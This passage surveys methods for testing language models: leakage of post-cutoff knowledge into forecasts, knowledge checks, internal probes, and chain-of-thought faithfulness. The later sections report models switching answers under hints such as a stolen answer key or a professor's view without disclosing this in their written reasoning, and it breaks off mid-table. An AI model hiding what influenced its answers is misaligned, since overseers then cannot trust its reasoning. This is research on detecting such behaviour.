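If a model follows an instruction to ignore what it knows about events after a cutoff, telling it that today's date is far in the future shouldn't change its forecast. Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) use this idea in *Fake Date Tests*. They gave three models the US interest rate, growth and inflation at 80 dates from 2005 to 2025 and asked for forecasts one year ahead. One version of the prompt gave the real date, and the other gave the same statistics but said that it was February 2030. Apart from the statistics supplied, both versions told the model to use only knowledge from at least three years before the real date.

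This is a matched-pair test in which the date is the feature that varies, so it doesn't require outcomes or a known training cutoff. Eliseev and Seleznev collected 100 forecasts per version and compared their whole distributions. Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1 failed the test on all three variables, even after a Bonferroni correction.

The differences were largest around the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic. In November 2008, growth was 0.8%, inflation 3.7% and the interest rate 1%. With the real date, the models mostly treated these figures as the start of a recession and forecast low values. With the 2030 date, they gave more weight to inflation and forecast higher values. DeepSeek's explanations of its real-date forecasts often cited only the supplied statistics and would have seemed reasonable without the comparison to the 2030 forecasts.

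A date could affect a forecast for other reasons, so Eliseev and Seleznev also compared future dates with each other, using a cutoff close to the models' release. Most of these differences were much smaller. Qwen3's growth forecasts varied with the month, but they still failed when the real and fake dates had the same month.

If a model fails this test, knowledge from after the cutoff probably affected its forecast, but that knowledge needn't include the outcome. A forecaster in November 2008 would have known about the banking crisis, and so might a model that ignored the three-year gap. A second test moved the cutoff up to the real forecast date, so the models were allowed to use such background knowledge. They failed again, but this test can't separate background knowledge from knowledge of the future. Some answers contained clear leaks. In a forecast dated August 2008, Qwen3 mentioned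 the sharp fall in oil prices "in late 2008 and early 2009".

### Hiding names and figures

Masking replaces names, dates and sometimes numbers with labels such as "FIRM_1", so that the model can't recall the case. Gao and colleagues showed that a model may need very few details to do so. They gave Llama 3.3 only the name Kodak, its stock ticker and the date 29 July 2020, and asked whether the share price rose. The model put the probability of "up" at 0.9999. The price had soared after news of a government loan.

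Masking names and numbers also removes evidence. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company that plans to lay off 10,000 employees. The plan is a bad sign if the company is a struggling retailer but may be a good one if it is a profitable technology company. After masking, the two announcements can look identical.

To measure the loss from masking, one study had GPT-4o mini predict credit downgrades from company earnings calls held after its training cutoff. The model couldn't remember those outcomes, so masking had no leaked memory to remove. Its predictions from the original text were still better, and its predictions from the masked text added nothing significant to them. About 41% of the loss came from changes in which evidence the model cited, and the other 59% came from different readings of passages it still cited.

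If accuracy falls after masking, the masking may have kept the model from recalling the outcome, or it may have removed information the model needed to predict well. Repeating the comparison on events after the model's training cutoff helps separate these explanations, because only the second can apply when the outcome wasn't in the training data. Masking may also fail to hide the case, since models can sometimes identify a company from the surrounding text.

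### Waiting for new events

Using only events after the cutoff removes the outcome from the model's knowledge, but leaves far fewer cases. Gao and colleagues had 91,357 headlines from 2012 to 2023 and 7,568 from 2024, after Llama 3.3's cutoff. With a twelfth of the data, standard errors are about 3.5 times as large, so an effect can lose statistical significance without disappearing. Their recall question gives clearer evidence that the model's memory stopped at the cutoff. In 7,806 queries about 2024, the model answered "unknown" and never gave "up" and "down" a combined probability above 0.0001. The newest models have the fewest usable cases because the least time has passed since their cutoffs.

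Comparing scores before and after the cutoff doesn't measure leakage reliably either. Zhang and Stadie tested five leading models only on questions that resolved after their cutoffs, so none could have memorised the answers. Four still did significantly better on the earlier questions, by up to 0.061 in Brier score relative to a human crowd. They probably knew more about the background to events soon after their training ended.

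A model's background knowledge should fade gradually, while its memory of outcomes should end abruptly at the training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie therefore look for a jump in the model's advantage over the crowd at the cutoff. To check the method, they trained two copies of a model on the same news-style documents, but included the outcomes for only one copy. That copy's advantage dropped by 0.052 at the artificial cutoff, while the other copy showed no significant jump.

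Among current models, Zhang and Stadie found a clear jump only for GPT-5.5, of 0.078. For four models compared with others from different developers, the test could reliably detect only jumps above 0.05 to 0.11, so smaller leaks remain possible. Li and colleagues report larger jumps of about 0.13 for GPT-5.1 and 0.17 for DeepSeek-V3.2, each at the model's own cutoff. These jumps are better evidence of remembered outcomes than their comparison on shared questions, because a gradual loss of background knowledge wouldn't produce a sudden change. But Li and colleagues used quarterly averages, which can make a steep decline look like a jump. Zhang and Stadie's results also suggest that leaks this large aren't universal.

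*FinForesight* (2026) warns that giving a model web search may reintroduce information from after the forecast date, even when searches are filtered by date. The paper adds that it remains unclear whether historical backtests reflect live forecasting in finance.

### Training on older text

The most thorough method is to train a model only on text from before a chosen date, then test it on the many events that came later. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) includes a model trained only on text up to 1999, which leaves more than two decades of outcomes it can't have seen.

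The resulting models are much weaker than frontier models. Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DatedGPT*, trained twelve models with 1.3 billion parameters each, one for every year from 2013 to 2024. Each took about 2,000 hours of processor time. The reported versions scored 23% to 24% on MMLU, where random guessing gives 25%. Kelly, Malamud and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, trained models with up to 4 billion parameters that performed nearly as well as ordinary models of similar size, though they lagged on several tasks. Models this small can make updating errors that a frontier model wouldn't, and they may not be capable enough to make some of the errors a frontier model does.

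Models trained only on earlier years are more useful for measuring leakage within one family. Yan and colleagues had their models judge whether headlines were good or bad for a company's shares. For models trained only on earlier years, a typical difference in judgement was associated with a difference of 0.283 percentage points in the next day's return, compared with 0.330 for the 2024 model, whose training covered the whole period. The architecture and headlines were the same, so the increase probably reflects knowledge from later years.

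*TEMPO* (2026) aims to keep a model capable while training it not to use information from after the cutoff date in each question. It assumes that leakage comes from how a model uses knowledge rather than from what it stores. The outcome would still be in the model's weights, so a tester would have to check that it no longer affected the forecasts. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) offers one way to check, which is to split a model's stated reasons into dated claims and estimate how much each contributed to the prediction. This method covers only the claims a model writes down, and Li and colleagues found a large advantage on old questions even when almost none of the written claims used information from after the cutoff.

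## Testing separately what the model knows

A tester who can't control what a model knows can still measure it. The tester asks the model, in separate conversations, about the facts a task requires, then gives it the task and sorts its errors by whether it knew those facts.

Simhi, Herzig and colleagues used an early version of this test to study hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact (*Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, 2024). They collected six answers to each trivia question from three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They counted a fact as unknown if all six answers were wrong and as known if all six were right. They then asked about the known facts again with a different prompt.

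The models then got 4% to 24% of the known facts wrong. The highest rates came from prompts containing wrong answers to other questions, but even a request for factual answers caused some errors. Llama 3.1 had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but after such a request it named the Arctic fox. Adding an instruction to be factual regardless of any problems in the text corrected 9% to 51% of the errors on known facts, but at most about 3% of those on unknown facts. This supports treating the two kinds of error differently.

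Simhi and colleagues left out every fact that a model got right between one and five times out of six. Some borderline facts will still have been counted as known. If a model has a 90% chance of answering correctly each time, it gets all six right more than half the time.

### Stored facts and recalled facts

Calderon and colleagues separated storing a fact from recalling it. Their benchmark, WikiProfile, contains 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, each linking two things, such as a band and the club where it first played. There are ten questions per fact:

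- Two test storage. They supply the page's text up to the fact, typically about 100 words, and have the model either complete the sentence or answer a question about it.
- Four test recall without that text. Two ask for the item that comes second on the page and two ask for the one that comes first, which Calderon and colleagues call reverse questions.
- Four are multiple-choice versions, which test whether the model recognises the answer.

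Thirteen models answered each question eight times without thinking, meaning reasoning before the answer, and eight times with it. The grade g for a question is the number of correct answers divided by the number of correct and incorrect ones. The definitions are

encoded: g > 0.5 on at least one storage question, without thinking

known: g > 0.5 on all four recall questions.

Calderon and colleagues exclude thinking from the storage test because a model could use it to infer a fact it hadn't stored. The definitions give five profiles.

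| Profile | Encoded | Known without thinking | Known with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | Not needed |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | No | Yes |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | No |
| Encoding failure | No | No | No |
| Inference without encoding | No | No | Yes |

Frontier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. Without thinking, they failed to recall a quarter to a third of all the facts, and with thinking they still failed to recall 11% to 12%. Thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that reasoning models had encoded but couldn't recall directly, but only 5% to 20% of the facts they hadn't encoded.

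Larger models store more facts, but they don't necessarily recall what they store. Encoding failures fell from 85% of facts in the Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters to 23% in the one with 27 billion. Over the same range, recall failures made up a growing share of the remaining errors.

The gap between storage and recall depends partly on how they are defined. A model counts as having encoded a fact if it passes at least one of two questions, but it counts as knowing the fact only if it passes all four. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing any question, independently of the others. It would encode 1 − 0.1² = 99% of facts and know only 0.9⁴ = 66%, even though it did equally well on storage and recall questions. Real results aren't independent, so this exaggerates the effect. Calderon and colleagues found that changing the 0.5 threshold made little difference, but that doesn't test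 the choice between "at least one" and "all".

This problem affects the results for each direction less. Without thinking, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts when asked in the page's direction and 74% when asked in reverse. A real gap remains, but it is smaller than the headline figures suggest.

### Recall depends on the question and on reasoning

Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth. The difference in recall was much larger. Without thinking, it recalled 84.6% of the popular facts it had encoded and 63.3% of the rare ones.

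The direction of a question also affects how well models answer it, but its phrasing doesn't seem to. Calderon and colleagues ran 104 comparisons between questions that stayed close to the page's wording and more natural versions, and found no significant effects. Almost all the models did worse on reverse questions when answering from memory, but none did clearly worse on them when the questions were multiple-choice. The models had stored the link and could recognise it, but had trouble producing it in that direction.

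Thinking helped most where recall was weakest, raising Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20.1 percentage points for rare facts and 11.3 for popular ones. The questions require no chain of inference, so Calderon and colleagues conclude that thinking mainly helps a model retrieve facts it has stored.

This means information and reasoning can't be cleanly separated. A model's information set includes only what it can recall when it answers, so reasoning can enlarge that set. If a forecast improves when a model reasons first, the model may have weighed its evidence better, or it may have remembered a useful precedent.

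A separate knowledge check can misclassify an error. Suppose Model E learned in training that the report is right 80% of the time and gives that figure when asked. While forecasting, it doesn't recall the figure, assumes two thirds, and correctly calculates 0.67 from that. Because Model E passes the check, its error looks like Model B's faulty updating, but it is a recall failure. If the tester puts the figure in the prompt, Model E's forecast moves to 0.80, while Model B's stays at 0.67.

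Failing a check doesn't prove that the model lacks the fact. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) found that when a model's usual answer is wrong, the correct one can appear occasionally in repeated samples. Training that rewarded those rare correct answers made recall reliable without adding new facts.

*On the Tip of the Tongue* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) looked for stored facts by giving models the first token of the correct answer. In 16 open models with up to 72 billion parameters, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on English questions whose answers had at least two tokens. Giving a random first token lowered accuracy.

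The cue itself carries information, so a corrected answer might be a good guess. To check this, Sok and colleagues compared correct first tokens with incorrect ones that suited the same type of answer and were equally probable under the model. Models continued the correct tokens more confidently, which suggests that they had stored those answers. Models could also solve most of the errors that the cue corrected by reasoning without it. These results make stored knowledge a likely explanation overall, but they don't establish it for any single answer.

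### Pairing a task with a knowledge check

Jullien, Valentino and Freitas (2025), in *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation*, applied the method to clinical reasoning. They tested o3, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 3.2 3B on four kinds of task, in which the models had to decide whether a statement followed from a clinical description, contradicted it or did neither. Each item also came with two statements that tested the relevant knowledge, one true and one false.

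In one item, a patient with severe kidney disease takes 1,000 mg of metformin twice a day. The statement to assess is that the treatment should improve her blood sugar, lower her cardiovascular risk and protect her kidneys. The answer key labels this statement a contradiction because metformin is unsafe for such a patient. The true knowledge statement is that this dose is contraindicated because severe kidney disease greatly increases the risk of lactic acidosis.

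Average accuracy was 0.918 on the knowledge checks and 0.25 on the tasks. On tasks like the metformin one, which require combining several details, average accuracy was 0.04. When a model answered the same item ten times, an average of 87% of its answers agreed, so the errors were mostly systematic. Jullien and colleagues conclude that the models have the clinical knowledge but lack the internal structure to apply it.

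That conclusion is stronger than the evidence allows. Each task had only ten items, and random guessing among three labels would score about 0.33. A model that couldn't reason would tend to score near that level, not near zero. The strongest models also didn't do best. On judging clinical risk, o3 scored 0.00 and the small Llama model scored highest, at about 0.26. Scores this far below chance suggest that the models shared a wrong rule or consistently disagreed with the answer key.

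The answer key is open to dispute. When a claim that a drug works is based on a trial with no comparison group, the template used to create the items labels it "contradiction". But such a trial leaves the claim open, which is "neutral" under the paper's own definitions, and the paper's discussion treats "neutral" as the correct answer. If the scoring followed the template, it penalised correct answers.

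*MedUPS* (2026) shows how much an answer key can matter. Models had to predict what a published case report recorded next, and were right on 58.7% of questions about what to do. A language model then sorted the failures on those questions. It classed none as clinical errors and about three quarters as disagreements over which of several reasonable steps came first. But it was instructed not to call a failure clinical if in doubt, and no clinician checked its sorting, so the true number of clinical errors is probably higher.

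The knowledge checks in the clinical study also gave the models part of the reasoning. The metformin statement names the drug, the kidney disease and the danger, so a model only has to recognise that they belong together. In the task, the model has to notice for itself that kidney function matters, and it could fail to do so even if it knows every relevant fact. Researchers could also ask the model which details of the case matter before asking for its answer. If it leaves out kidney function, the problem arises before it weighs any evidence.

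Other medical studies sort errors by reading what a model wrote, and they differ on the main cause. In *Didactic knowledge or Clinical Cases?* (2026), most errors were knowledge errors for every version of a medical model. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), knowledge errors made up 21.5% of Llama 3.1 8B's wrong answers and breaks in reasoning 34.5%. The two studies used different models, but the sorting is also unreliable. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, two experts sorting errors into these categories scored only 0.61, and the language model used for the sorting scored 0.30.

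*CLExEval* (2026) counts how often the correct diagnosis appears in the reasoning behind a wrong answer. The correct diagnosis appeared in 68.6% of GPT-4o mini's 86 failures and 44% of the 100 failures of HuatuoGPT, a medical model. A model that lists the correct diagnosis among several candidates has recalled the name but may still lack the facts needed to choose it.

### Telling two scientists apart

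*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence from a larger study of newer models. The study uses 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gives both names and a description that fits either person, then adds a fact that rules one of them out. Two separate questions test whether the model knows how that fact applies to each scientist.

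| Model and setting | Errors overall | Errors when both checks were right | Errors in other cases | Share of all errors made with both checks right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low thinking | 23.9% | 19.0% | 39.7% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high thinking | 6.2% | 2.6% | 28.9% | 36% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 37.2% | 34.5% | 41.3% | 55% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 10.6% | 6.0% | 27.9% | 45% |
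| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low thinking | 2.5% | 2.0% | 19.0% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high thinking | 3.1% | 2.6% | 27.3% | 80% |
| GPT-5.2, low thinking | 11.8% | 7.9% | 34.5% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2, high thinking | 10.3% | 6.2% | 37.2% | 53% |

In the last column, Gemini has the largest share of errors made despite passing both checks. But it passed both on about 97% of questions, so few of its errors could fall anywhere else, and the large share doesn't mean that it used its knowledge badly. The error rate among questions with both checks right is a better measure, and Gemini's was among the lowest. Gemini also helped to write the questions, which may have given it an advantage.

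Hu and colleagues attribute the errors that models make despite having the relevant knowledge to faulty inference, in which a familiar association overrides the deciding fact. But when they put both scientists' profiles in the prompt, six of the eight configurations made no errors, and the worst had an error rate of 3.4%. So the models could compare the scientists when given the facts. This result fits Model E's recall failure at least as well as it fits faulty inference, because the models may not have retrieved the deciding fact when they saw only the names.

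The models made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one. The simplest version of the familiar-association account, in which models favour well-known names, predicts more errors, so that prediction also failed. Hu and colleagues suggest that the associations instead link particular people to particular awards, institutions or fields. They couldn't test this directly, because the models' training data aren't public.

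Errors are harder to blame on recall when the prompt contains the deciding detail. Hu and colleagues also wrote 500 everyday questions, similar to asking whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The distance suggests walking, but the car has to be there. Error rates were 3.6% for Gemini, 8.8% for GPT, 16.2% for Claude and 36.4% for DeepSeek without reasoning.

### Reading information from inside a model

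Researchers can also look for knowledge in a model's internal state. As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers. A linear probe is a simple formula that predicts some quantity from one of these lists:

prediction = softmax(Wh + b),

where h is the list, W and b are numbers that the researcher fits, and softmax turns the results into probabilities.

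*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* used probes on Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. In its simplest game, the model and an opponent each choose A or B every round, and the opponent chooses A with a fixed probability that the model doesn't know. The researchers generated 4,000 games and recorded h at the last token of the prompt, just before the model chose. Because they knew the opponent's true probability, they could fit W and b to 65% of the games, without changing the language model. They used another 15% to choose the settings and the remaining 20% to test the probe.

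A probe might work out the answer itself from a record of the game in h. As a control, the researchers trained the same kind of formula directly on the payoffs and past actions. It predicted the opponent's probability almost as well as the probe did, since that probability is close to a count of past choices. But it did no better than chance on two quantities that require more calculation, the game's equilibrium (a pair of strategies where neither player gains by changing theirs alone) and which of two described types the opponent belonged to. The probe predicted both better than chance, so the model must have transformed the raw data.

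The control doesn't prove that the model had calculated those quantities. Even a network with random weights combines its inputs in many complicated ways, and a linear formula can sometimes compute an answer from those combinations. Running the same probe on an untrained network would test for this.

The researchers also asked the models to state their beliefs about the same quantities. In four of five tasks, including a poker game and a hidden-identity game, the stated beliefs were less accurate than the probe's predictions, which the researchers call "internal beliefs". But the probe had learned from many games with known answers, while the models answered without that training.

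In the running example, suppose a tester trains a probe to predict the event from each model's internal state. Model A's state contains only the garbled copy, so after a favourable copy the probe's best prediction is 0.67. The states of Models B and C record the true report. The event happens in 80% of cases after a favourable report, so the probe predicts 0.80 for both models, even if neither has calculated that figure. The probe can therefore distinguish Model A's missing information from the other two faults, but it can't tell Model B's faulty updating from Model C's mistaken assumption.

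### From beliefs to actions

The game study also compared the models' beliefs with their choices. Suppose playing A earns 8 points if the opponent plays A and 2 otherwise, while playing B earns 5 if the opponent plays A and 4 otherwise. A player who thinks the opponent has a 30% chance of playing A should expect 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 2 = 3.8 points from A and 4.3 from B, and should choose B.

Choosing the best action for the probed belief would have raised the expected payoff in about 95% of games. That figure includes games where the gain was tiny, so the average payoff is more informative. Llama's choices achieved only 34.4% of the possible improvement over random play, and acting on the probed belief would have achieved nearly all of the rest. The models also failed to choose the best action for the beliefs they stated.

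Part of this gap came from a preference for the letter A. When A was the best action, Llama often gave it a probability above 0.9, but it gave B much less when B was best. Llama still favored A when the researchers listed B first. The models also had to answer with a single letter in this game, so they could not write out the calculation.

Newer models did better, although the researchers could test only their stated beliefs because companies don't give access to the models' internal states. Acting on GPT-5.4 mini's stated beliefs would have improved its payoff in only 8.5% of games with two actions to choose from, but in 28.1% of games with three. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned before answering, mostly lost the preference for a letter.

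A probe can find information that has little effect on what a model does. To test whether the models used what the probe found, the researchers added the probe's weights to the model's internal state, pushing it towards a different belief about the opponent. In the two-action games, this moved the model's choices towards those that matched the new belief in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. In poker, the effect on gpt-oss was close to chance. The probed information had some influence, but the models may have based their choices mostly on something else.

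The researchers reply that later layers could read the accurate information, so a model that doesn't use it is still failing to act on what it has. That fairly describes the model's performance but doesn't identify the cause. The model may never have retrieved the information for the decision, or it may have retrieved it and given it too little weight.

A probe that finds nothing is also inconclusive. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a linear probe that does no better than a simple baseline doesn't show that the information is absent. The model may hold it in a form that a linear formula can't read, or at a different token from the one the researcher examined.

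## What the tests show about written reasoning

Anyone can read the reasoning a model writes before it answers, whereas probing the model's internal state requires access to it. Barez and colleagues estimate that 21.7% of 1,000 recent papers on such reasoning relied on it to interpret the model, including 14 of 35 medical papers. Relying on written reasoning in this way is safe only if it includes the factors that influenced the answer.

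### Correct answers and faithful text

In the running example, a favourable report should raise the probability from 0.50 to 0.80. Whether a model gets this right or wrong, its written reasoning may or may not include the cause of its answer.

| | Text reports what moved the answer | Text leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| Correct posterior | Answers 0.80 and writes that the report multiplies the odds by 4 | Answers 0.80 because the prompt contains someone else's forecast of 80%, and writes out Bayes' rule |
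| Wrong posterior | Answers 0.67 and writes that it is halving the report's weight to be cautious | Answers 0.67 because the user sounded doubtful, and writes that such reports vary in quality |

Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, print two responses that differ only in faithfulness. They asked QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model, which culture was once known as the temple-mound builders. It normally answered correctly with Mississippian, but switched to Hohokam when the prompt said a Stanford professor favoured that answer. In one response, the model wrote that Mississippian seemed the best fit but that it should respect the professor's choice. In the other, it asserted that the Hohokam were associated with temple mounds, without disclosing that the professor's view had influenced its answer.

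Written reasoning can also be unfaithful when the answer is correct. Barez and colleagues describe a model that calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct length of 13 without acknowledging the change, so it must have done something it didn't write down. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites a test by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

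### The mention rate

Tests with randomised features give the most direct evidence about faithfulness. If adding a feature changes the answer and the text doesn't mention it, the text is unfaithful on that point. Over many cases,

mention rate = (cases where the feature changed the answer and the text mentions it) / (cases where the feature changed the answer).

Suppose a tester asks a model 200 questions twice, once with a hint that points to a wrong option and once without. In 50 cases the model switches to that option when given the hint, and in 15 of those its written reasoning mentions the hint. The mention rate is 15/50, or 30%. The other 150 cases don't count, because the reasoning can't be faulted for omitting a hint that had no effect.

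Some switches happen by chance. Chua and Evans found that models changed between 1% and 5% of their answers without any hint. Two accidental switches among the 50 would hardly change the mention rate, but two among eight would change it a lot.

The rate is harder to calculate for forecasts because a probability can shift slightly without a clear switch. The tester has to average repeated answers to each version, then read the texts from cases where the averages clearly differ.

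### Faults that the text may not show

Predictable belief changes and incoherent probabilities are evidence of a fault in how a model updates, but they don't show where the fault appears in its written reasoning. Model B fails the coherence check whether its reasoning states that it is discounting the report or obscures the discount by discussing the report's quality.

A tester can learn more by applying Bayes' rule to the numbers within one text. If a model writes a prior of 0.50 and likelihoods of 0.80 and 0.20, Bayes' rule gives 0.80, so an answer of 0.67 doesn't follow from the written steps. One such gap could be an arithmetic error, but gaps in the same direction across many texts suggest that something the model didn't write down influenced its answers. A match is weaker evidence about how the model got its answer, because the model could have produced likelihoods to fit an answer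 it had already reached.

Models sometimes settle on an answer early. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) could read the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B from internal signals well before another model could infer them from the text. The gap was largest on easy questions that mainly required recall. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) found that models often reach a stable answer in a single step, and that the remaining steps do not change its probability.

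This complicates the Martingale Scores of He and colleagues, whose judge estimated the model's beliefs from its written reasoning. Suppose a model immediately assigns an answer a probability of 0.90, then writes an argument that builds up to that answer. The judge might estimate 0.60, then 0.70, then 0.90. If the model writes this way whenever it favours an answer, high estimates will tend to be followed by higher ones, and the resulting positive score will reflect the model's style of argument, because its own probability never moved.

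Turning off a model's written reasoning can show whether a fault depends on it. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) reports that four models responded to how a source described its methods but barely distinguished valid statistics from impossible ones. Both results held with reasoning on or off, so the written reasoning neither caused the fault nor corrected it.

### Counting acknowledgements of hints

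Barez and colleagues trace this kind of experiment to Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 prompted GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 with solved examples in which the correct option was always in the same position. The pattern reduced accuracy by as much as 36% and never appeared in the models' explanations.

By 2025, researchers could test models trained specifically to reason. Chua and Evans applied a strict standard, under which the written reasoning had to both repeat the hint and describe its effect on the answer. When a professor's opinion had changed the answer, DeepSeek-R1 met this standard 59% of the time, compared with 7% for the ordinary DeepSeek model. The rates for three reasoning models were 17% to 35% when the hint was a black square beside one option, and near zero when the user asked "Are you sure?"

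Chua and Evans suggest that ordinary models learn to omit such influences because their training rewards explanations that look good to a reader. When they tested this idea with GPT-4o as the grader, it preferred responses that hid the hint. They call this evidence indirect because they had no access to the reward systems developers actually used.

Later in 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found lower mention rates, 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young then extended their design to 12 open-weight models and 498 multiple-choice questions. Five kinds of written hint changed 10,276 answers to the wrong option the hint favoured. Claude Sonnet 4, used as the judge, found that the models mentioned the hint in 69.7% of these cases overall, with rates ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained little of the variation.

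Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, almost twice the earlier one. Young's hints were more explicit, the judge's definition of acknowledgement was broader, and the model may have changed.

Verdicts depend on the judge even when the texts are the same. A companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026), compared Claude's verdicts with those of a system that searched for key phrases and passed unclear cases to three other models.

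| What the hint told the model | Mention rate, Claude as judge | Mention rate, key phrases and three models |
|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this option before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this option is right | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's data tags list this option as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| A stolen answer key lists this option | 79.4% | 88.4% |

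For the professor hint, the second system credited 883 texts that Claude rejected, while Claude credited only two that the second system rejected. Young attributes the difference to their standards, since a key phrase shows that the model mentioned the professor, whereas Claude had to decide whether the answer depended on the professor. The choice of judge also changed the ranking of models, and Qwen3.5-27B fell from first place to seventh under Claude.

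Random switching may partly explain why the lowest figure in the table is so low. The hint about a previous choice changed only 650 of 5,976 answers. If 5% of all answers switched at random and a third of those landed on the hinted option, about 100 of the 650 switches would be accidental. The mention rate among the other 550 or so would then be about 42%.

Human judges may disagree about whether a model's written reasoning is faulty or unfaithful. In *Lightweight Language Models are Prone to Reasoning Errors for Complex Computational Phenotyping*, Pungitore, Yadav and colleagues (2025) had pairs of reviewers check how small models classified patients' breathing support. The reviewers scored faulty logic and unfaithfulness separately, and their agreement was generally poor on both.

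The rate of acknowledgement also depends on whether the judge reads the reasoning or the final answer. In a simple keyword count, Young found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged hints in 93% of its reasoning and none of its answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that in 55.4% of influenced cases, an acknowledgement appeared only in the reasoning, where a user who sees just the final answer would miss it.

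### Hints in more ordinary places

Some hints used in tests, such as a stolen answer key, rarely appear in real prompts. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, used more natural cues about a user's preferences. In one scenario, the user asks about a county vote on resettling refugees, and the cue suggests that the user is liberal or conservative. The cue either stated the preference or left the model to infer it, and it appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, as when an agent reads someone's email.

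All 15 open-weight models acknowledged tailoring their answers more often when the cue was in the user's message than in a tool result, and more often when it was stated than implied. The difference between message and tool result ranged from 0.08 for GLM 5.2 to 0.77 for OLMo 3.1-32B.

A low mention rate matters less if a model rarely follows the cue, so Gema and colleagues also calculated

unmentioned influence = share of answers that follow the cue × (1 − mention rate).

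A model that follows the cue half the time and acknowledges this in 40% of those cases has an unmentioned influence of 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%. A model that follows the cue 10% of the time has an unmentioned influence of only 9%, even if it acknowledges this in just 10% of those cases. Unmentioned influence was also higher for tool results than for user messages in every model, by 3 to 21 percentage points.

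Some of these answers may have matched the preference by accident. Every scenario appears with both preferences, so a model that ignored the cue and always took the same side would match the preference half the time. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by excluding cases in which the model took a firm side without a cue. But if cues in tool results had less influence, more of the matches there would be accidental, and the model would have no influence to report in those cases. This could explain part of the gap.

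### Changing the written reasoning

Hint experiments test whether the written reasoning mentions an influence on the answer. A tester can also change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took correct solutions from Gemma 2 9B, altered one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. The altered step led to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time in primary-school maths, 22.3% in general knowledge and 40.9% in a set of harder reasoning tasks. When they altered only numbers, the rate on hard arithmetic was 64.5%.

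If the answer follows the altered step, the text influences the answer. If it stays correct, the model may have ignored its text or noticed the error and fixed it. Jia and Mu found these two cases hard to tell apart. The share of correct continuations labelled as ignoring the error ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%, depending on the wording of the judge's instructions. A model can also rely on its text and still recover from an error by checking each step against the question. The low rate on easy maths is therefore weak evidence that the original reasoning was only for show.

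Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, gave 13 models the start of a solution to primary-school maths problems, corrupted in one of five ways. Arithmetic errors reduced average accuracy the most, from 96% to 78%. Gemma 3 4B fell from 95% to 39%, GPT-5.2 fell only from 99% to 92%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was unaffected. Irrelevant extra steps made almost no difference.

Some responses to arithmetic errors showed more clearly than others how the model handled the error. GPT-4o mini accepted the incorrect sum 42 + 14 = 54 and carried the mistake through to its answer. Gemini 3 Flash identified an error as a typo and corrected it. Mistral Large wrote that it would correct any mistakes and used the right figure, but never identified the wrong one. Gemini and Mistral reached the same correct answer, but only Gemini's text shows what it changed.

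Llama 3.1 8B lost 35 points in this experiment, far more than expected from the 3.9% that Jia and Mu found for a model of similar size on the same kind of problem. The difference may be because Jia and Mu altered the model's own solution, while Aravindan and Kejriwal supplied someone else's. A model may rely on a partial solution because it came with the question, so following an error in it is weaker evidence about how the model uses its own reasoning.

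### Supplying facts that conflict with the model's own

In *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models questions that require several facts, such as where the spouse of the UK prime minister was born. They first tested each fact separately, then supplied the ones the model had got wrong. They scored whether the answer was correct and whether the written reasoning contained every required fact. The published rates imply the following breakdown.

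| Model and task | All facts, correct answer | All facts, wrong answer | Fact missing, correct answer | Fact missing, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, Wikipedia questions | 70.8% | 0.7% | 22.9% | 5.6% |
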